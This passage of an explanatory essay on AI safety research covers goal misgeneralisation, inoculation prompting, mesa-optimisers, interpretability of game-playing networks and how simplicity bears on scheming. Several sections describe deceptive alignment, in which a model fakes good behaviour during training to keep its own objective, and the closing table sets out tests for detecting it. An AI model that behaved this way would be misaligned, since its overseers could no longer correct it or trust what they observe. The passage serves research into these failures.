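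Later training on good data has a similar limitation. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove nearly all the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. After Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the Python instruction, the rate was about ten times as high but still only 0.41 per cent, so the extra training had removed most of the conditional misalignment too.

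More misalignment also remains when the training answers are more surprising to the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation sentence that asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the training answers, restoring the sentence led to misaligned answers on other subjects about 22 per cent of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was about 12 per cent, and two similar sentences had no observed effect. In experiments with two other models, conditional misalignment increased with the training answers' negative log-likelihood, which is proportional to the number of bits needed to encode them with the model. This is some of the most direct evidence for an explanation in terms of bits, but the experiments measured the bits needed to encode the data, not the length of either rule.

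*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls inoculation the leading defence against emergent misalignment, but notes that restoring or paraphrasing the inoculating sentence can bring the misalignment back. Tan and colleagues had tested inoculation only on models that learned from written answers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied it in reinforcement learning. In a test with two tasks, it did better than a related method that marks the bad behaviour with a specially trained token. Adding further instructions to every prompt noticeably weakened the related method but made little difference to ordinary inoculation.

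A developer who tests an inoculated model only with ordinary questions could easily miss suppressed behaviour that other prompts can bring back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts which bring back most of this behaviour put the model into an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produces. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than measures based on its text alone. If the result holds more widely, developers could use the similarity to find risky prompts to test, including ones that look harmless to a human reader.

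## A lunar lander that seeks red ground, and whether it needs an internal optimiser

A language model can give harmful answers without searching for ways to do harm. In 2020 Matthew Barnett described an imaginary spacecraft to show that a system can also steer a vehicle to the wrong place without planning towards a goal of its own. Steering looks more like planning than answering does, because it takes a long series of well-chosen actions.

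His example uses Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which an agent fires thrusters to bring a craft down on a landing pad. It earns the usual reward for landing there safely. A patch of ground counts as a landing pad if it lies between two flags, but during training every pad is also red. The trained agent could then be a short list of rules:

```
repeat:
    find the red ground
    if it is to the left:     left thruster 45%, right thruster 50%
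    if it is to the right:    left thruster 50%, right thruster 45%
    if it is directly below:  both thrusters 35%
```

After training, the agent reaches a place where the landing pads are blue and a crater is red, and it steers competently into the crater. Barnett conceded that a soft landing in a crater is hardly a catastrophe, and suggested imagining a vehicle that veers off into the crater instead.

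Under these rules, the agent checks where the red ground is at each moment and applies the matching thrust. This involves no internal search, because the agent doesn't generate possible landings, predict how each would turn out and compare them. A real craft would also need rules for its speed and tilt, but those could have the same form.

The lander fits the definition of goal misgeneralisation, since the reward was correct and the agent is still good at landing. The example was built so that red ground and flagged ground went together. A test for red is probably shorter than a test for two flags with ground between them, though the agents that followed shape instead of colour are a reason not to assume this. Because nobody trained this lander, it shows that an agent can have a misgeneralised goal without doing search, but not that training would produce such an agent.

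Barnett also considered in what sense the lander is mistaken. It had accurate information about where the red ground was, although one could say that it believed the crater was a landing pad.

### Is a list of rules an objective?

A handful of thruster rules could not run a dangerous system, so Barnett also described a larger agent. It has the same outer loop, but each rule calls a subroutine, which might prove a theorem or compute the fastest route to Paris. He called this design a switch-case agent, after the programming construct that selects an action based on which case applies. Some of the subroutines may search, but the outer rules determine which one runs and when. If red ground triggers the landing routine, a lander with an excellent trajectory planner will still land in the crater, though more smoothly.

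Evan Hubinger, who had led the 2019 work on mesa-optimisers, objected that this is still optimisation, with a switch selecting the objective. He considered objectives that change from case to case quite natural. He also objected that a system probably needs optimisation to have capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he said he was very uncertain about this.

Barnett answered the first objection with the example of a person who has instructions to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. It is more natural to say that this person follows a rule than that they maximise the probability of being a doctor in the worlds with heads and a lawyer in the worlds with tails. For any behaviour, including the bottle cap's, an observer can afterwards make up an objective that it maximises. Barnett thinks the choice of description matters because it determines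 what people look for when they inspect a system. Someone who searched the lander for an objective would not find one, but they would find the test for red if they looked for the conditions of its rules.

Hubinger replied that a fixed switch is easy to interpret, so it wouldn't make inspection much harder. He was more concerned about agents whose own optimisation changes their objectives, as he thought happens in people.

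The second objection is harder to answer. Barnett's larger agent doesn't refute it, because that agent's most impressive abilities come from subroutines that may themselves search. Others in the discussion asked why evolution produced brains that plan if bundles of rules would have worked equally well. But an agent that searches only some of the time can still be dangerous, and can need almost as much guarding as one that searches constantly. People still disagree about whether the fault would lie in the search's objective or in the rules that start the search, and the lander shows that the second possibility is at least coherent.

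### When the shortest program is a search

The argument from short models does not depend on an internal optimiser. However, Hubinger and colleagues argue that the same preference for short descriptions would favour one, because a search procedure can be shorter than a list of the actions it finds.

Their example is a learner that has to output a path through one long maze. At a junction with three ways forward, recording the right one takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so a path with 2,000 such junctions takes about 3,170 bits. Suppose a general maze-solving program takes 2,000 bits, however long the maze is. The program is then the shorter description once the path has more than about 1,260 junctions. Beyond that length, a learner that minimised description length would acquire a program for solving any maze, although it had trained on only one.

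The program also needs an objective. Hubinger and colleagues point out that many more objectives fit the training than match the intended one everywhere, so they expect several of the wrong ones to be shorter than any right one. In the red-door example from the first section, the 5,000 bits for navigation could be a search procedure, with the 20-bit test for red as its objective. The agent would then be a mesa-optimiser, and the argument from short models would still explain why it goes to red things.

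A second argument concerns variety. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend, and the environment consists of N situations that each need a completely different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself costs training f(x) bits. The rest goes into ready-made rules and has to be shared among the situations, so each situation gets

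(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. If every bit of search ability costs 50 bits to build, this equals P/N + x(1 − 50/N), and search is worth building only when there are more than 50 situations. That fits the contrast between noughts and crosses, where a few rules give perfect play, and chess, where players constantly reach new positions.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. Its conclusion depends largely on the assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy, but a rule such as "steer towards red ground" applies in all of them. The maze example has a similar weakness. Keeping one hand on the wall leads from the entrance to the exit of any maze whose walls are all connected to its outer boundary. This rule is probably much shorter than a search with an objective, and it never compares routes. A short program that generalises may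 therefore be neither a list of turns nor an optimiser.

### The cost of searching

The 2022 post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* disputes the compression argument because description length ignores running time. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Sorting ten items this way takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Human programmers often prefer short programs to save their own time, but a network has to produce its output within a fixed amount of computation.

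The post considers, as an example, a network that can perform at most 50 steps in sequence, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, or 5 billion operations in all. If a game offers 30 moves at every turn, looking three turns ahead means evaluating 27,000 positions, with about 185,000 operations for each. Looking five turns ahead means evaluating 24.3 million positions, with about 200 operations for each. The network could instead use the same operations to judge the current position more accurately without looking ahead. The post concludes that ordinary training is much less likely to produce search than people assume, and that training's preference for short programs, if it exists at all, is too weak to outweigh the extra computation that search requires.

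The evidence for a simplicity bias in earlier sections gives the compression argument little support. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity with a standard compression method, which only finds patterns that are quick to exploit. A short program can generate the digits of π, for instance, but an ordinary compressor can't shorten them. So a bias towards functions that this method can compress doesn't imply a bias towards short but slow programs, and programs that search are typically short but slow.

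Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They expected a penalty on running time to discourage mesa-optimisers, and noted that current training has no constraint as tight as DNA, through which evolution has to specify a whole brain. But they also warned that if a network does contain an optimiser, limiting its computation favours objectives that are easy to pursue over the intended one. Avoiding pain is such an objective for humans. A child who cared only about passing on its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

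The post allows for exceptions. In randomised mazes and other tasks with few regularities, search may be efficient compared with the alternatives, and a simplicity bias could then determine whether a model learns to search. The post's argument also doesn't cover control, as when a thermostat compares the current temperature with a target and acts on the difference. John Wentworth, who had defended the compression argument, replied that the post defines search too narrowly. He argued that trying candidates one by one is only the crudest way to search, and that people solving hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as search. But if search includes any general method of solving problems, the claim that capable systems will contain it becomes easier to defend and less informative about what is inside them.

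### Simplicity and scheming

The compression argument matters most to people who worry about scheming, in which an AI fakes good behaviour during training in order to gain power later. Many different long-term goals could motivate scheming, so training might produce a schemer with a very simple goal. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines how much simpler such a goal could be. It separates the length of a program that does what the network does from the number of parameters the network uses, and mostly considers the second. A capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward anyway, if only to understand its training, so the comparison depends on the extra parameters needed to make one concept rather than another its goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them, so at one parameter per bit a simpler goal saves about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth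 of a trillion-parameter model. A schemer may also need additional parameters for reasoning about when to cooperate. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference may be quite small. Whether 50 bits is small depends on how strongly training favours simplicity. They are a negligible share of the model's capacity, but under a strict simplicity prior they would give the simpler goal odds of about 10¹⁵ to one.

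A related argument relies on counting goals rather than measuring them. Very many goals would give a capable model a reason to behave well in training, and only a few of them amount to wanting what its trainers want, so a goal picked at random would probably make the model a schemer. Some defenders see this as another form of the simplicity argument, because a program that leaves its goal to chance is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. Carlsmith warns against conflating the two, since counting goals doesn't in itself involve simplicity. Critics object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise, because most functions that fit the training data are wrong everywhere else. The small yes-or-no networks partly support this objection, since some of the functions that fitted their training labels turned up more often than others. A count of goals is informative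 only if each goal is weighted by how readily training produces it, and nobody has measured those weights. The argument also assumes that the model can plan a deception, which requires computation and was far beyond the agents in CoinRun.

### Inside networks that play games

Researchers can also look inside trained networks for goals and search processes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using a network trained to move a mouse to cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse did not reliably go to either the cheese or the corner. Its behaviour fits several context-dependent drives, including one towards the cheese and one towards the corner.

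The two goals did not earn equal reward in this case, because a mouse that went to the corner and stopped there would often have missed the cheese. A learner that put reward first and used simplicity only to break ties should therefore have learned to go to the cheese. A defender can reply that nobody expects training to rank reward strictly above simplicity, and the theory tested on the grid agents does allow a simpler policy to survive even if it earns somewhat less reward. But the result casts doubt on whether we can always name the goal an agent has learned. The mouse is closer to Barnett's switch-case agent, with drives of varying strength instead of strict rules.

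More recent work has found planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had no explicit model for predicting the results of its moves. They trained simple classifiers on its internal activity to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

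They then changed the plans to see whether the agent's moves would change too. In levels built with a short and a long route, they added the internal pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and a pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long one. When they made these changes in the network's last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8 per cent of trials and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. With random patterns of similar size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

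In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the algorithm from the weights of a similar network. Parts of the network's memory, which they call path channels, store the direction in which a box or the agent will leave each square.

1. The network marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Other weights extend each route by a few squares at a time, preferring to continue straight ahead.
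3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from one step to the next cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. They also found a small difference between its values and its reward. In training, every step lost the agent 0.1 points, but the values in the path channels don't reflect the length of a route. The agent normally takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

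The network clearly constructs rival plans and selects among them. It is less clear that it explicitly represents an objective, as the definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires. It represents the targets, but which plan wins also depends partly on how fast routes grow, and that speed is built into the weights rather than represented as a score. Sokoban also favours planning, as does this type of network, which runs the same layers three times per move and keeps a memory between moves. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that memory would make mesa-optimisers more likely. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. These agents also pushed boxes onto targets, as their designers intended, so they are examples of internal search without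 a seriously misgeneralised goal.

### A correct plan that the network doesn't follow

The 2022 post includes a low-confidence guess that the move-proposing network in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, does no search of its own. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found that the move-proposing network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program trained in the same way, represents future moves and uses them. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then asked whether this look-ahead determines the network's choice of move.

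Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 chess puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move after some intermediate layer, but its final output was a different move. The network was still looking ahead in these puzzles, since it represented the later moves of the winning line and these affected its output. Most of the winning lines (87.3 per cent) involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The last layers put more weight on safe play than the earlier ones did. When the researchers pushed the network's activity towards giving less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

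The network has a second output, which estimates the chances of winning. In 97.0 per cent of these puzzles, that estimate was higher for the position after the winning move than after the move the network chose. The CoinRun agent's estimate of future reward didn't control its moves either.

Leela's network learns to match the results of a separate, hand-written search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, it put 93.1 per cent of its weight on the winning move on average, so the training objective did not cause the network's mistakes. A preference for safety that suits ordinary games apparently carried over to rare positions where it is wrong. This is more like the lander's rule about red ground than like a search with the wrong objective, although the network does look ahead. The causal tests cover only one network and don't show how it implements the preference. Nobody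 has measured whether the preference is simpler than following the look-ahead.

So finding search inside a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do. Search can also happen outside the network. Sandmann and colleagues mention the view that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, use the language model to guide a search through possible chains of thought. The 2022 post assumed a fixed budget of sequential steps, but a model that can write thousands of words before answering has a much larger budget. The post's argument from computing requirements is therefore weaker for such models, though their written reasoning is easier to inspect than a network's activity.

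### Which failures more data would fix

How much this matters in practice depends on whether better training data would correct the wrong goal. The lander's designers could add blue pads and red craters to its training. Following the rule about red ground would then earn less reward, so training would tend to replace it. As with the heater, the remedy is to vary the suspected cause independently of everything else.

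The same data should also work on a lander that plans routes to red ground, since its plans would lose reward too, so internal search alone doesn't make the data useless. The difficult case is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a model has its own objective, understands what its training rewards, and behaves accordingly for as long as this serves that objective. If such a lander recognises the blue pads as part of training, it will land on them and keep its objective.

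Their example of a lamp shows why the information in the data may not be enough. Pressing a button always turns the lamp on ten seconds later, and the agent earns reward when the lamp is lit. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that wants to press the button and one that wants to light the lamp both press the button as often as they can, and training selects agents only for their behaviour. The designers can separate these two agents by sometimes disconnecting the button, but they can't separate a deceptive model from an honest one with any example that the deceptive model recognises as training.

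Correcting a causal error can make a system behave worse. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist. It cleans well because it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. If it learned that the dirt still exists, it would stop cleaning.

Several observations would help to tell a wrong causal model from an objective that the system protects.

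| Test | If a wrong causal model is the whole story | If the system has its own objective and recognises training |
|---|---|---|
| Add examples that break the tie | The error disappears in similar situations, in training and in use | The error disappears only where the system takes itself to be in training |
| Give a new kind of evidence that training is over | The behaviour stays the same | The good behaviour may stop |
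| Block the usual way to the wrong target | The system often fails | The system looks for another way |
| Allow more computation before acting | Little changes | The system gets better at reaching the wrong target |
| Alter the internal representation of being in training | The behaviour stays the same | The good behaviour stops or returns |

No single row is decisive. The language models that gave harmful answers only when asked to format them as Python code would have looked cured in many tests, but a learned association between that format and bad answers is enough to explain their behaviour. The second test is less open to that kind of explanation, provided the new evidence doesn't resemble anything in the training data. A model that had only learned an association with a prompt's format shouldn't change its behaviour when given a newly invented reason to think that nobody is grading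 the answers any more.

The third and fourth tests detect search, whatever its purpose. The Sokoban agents would pass both while pursuing the intended goal, and a lander that planned its way to red ground with no representation of training would also pass both. These two tests help only in combination with the others.

For the last test, researchers would have to find the representation and then check that changing it alters what the system does. The check is needed because a network can compute something without acting on it, as the chess network did when it computed the winning move but played another. A change in behaviour would be strong evidence that the system distinguishes training from use, but wouldn't explain why it does. If nothing changed, the researchers might have altered the wrong part of the network.
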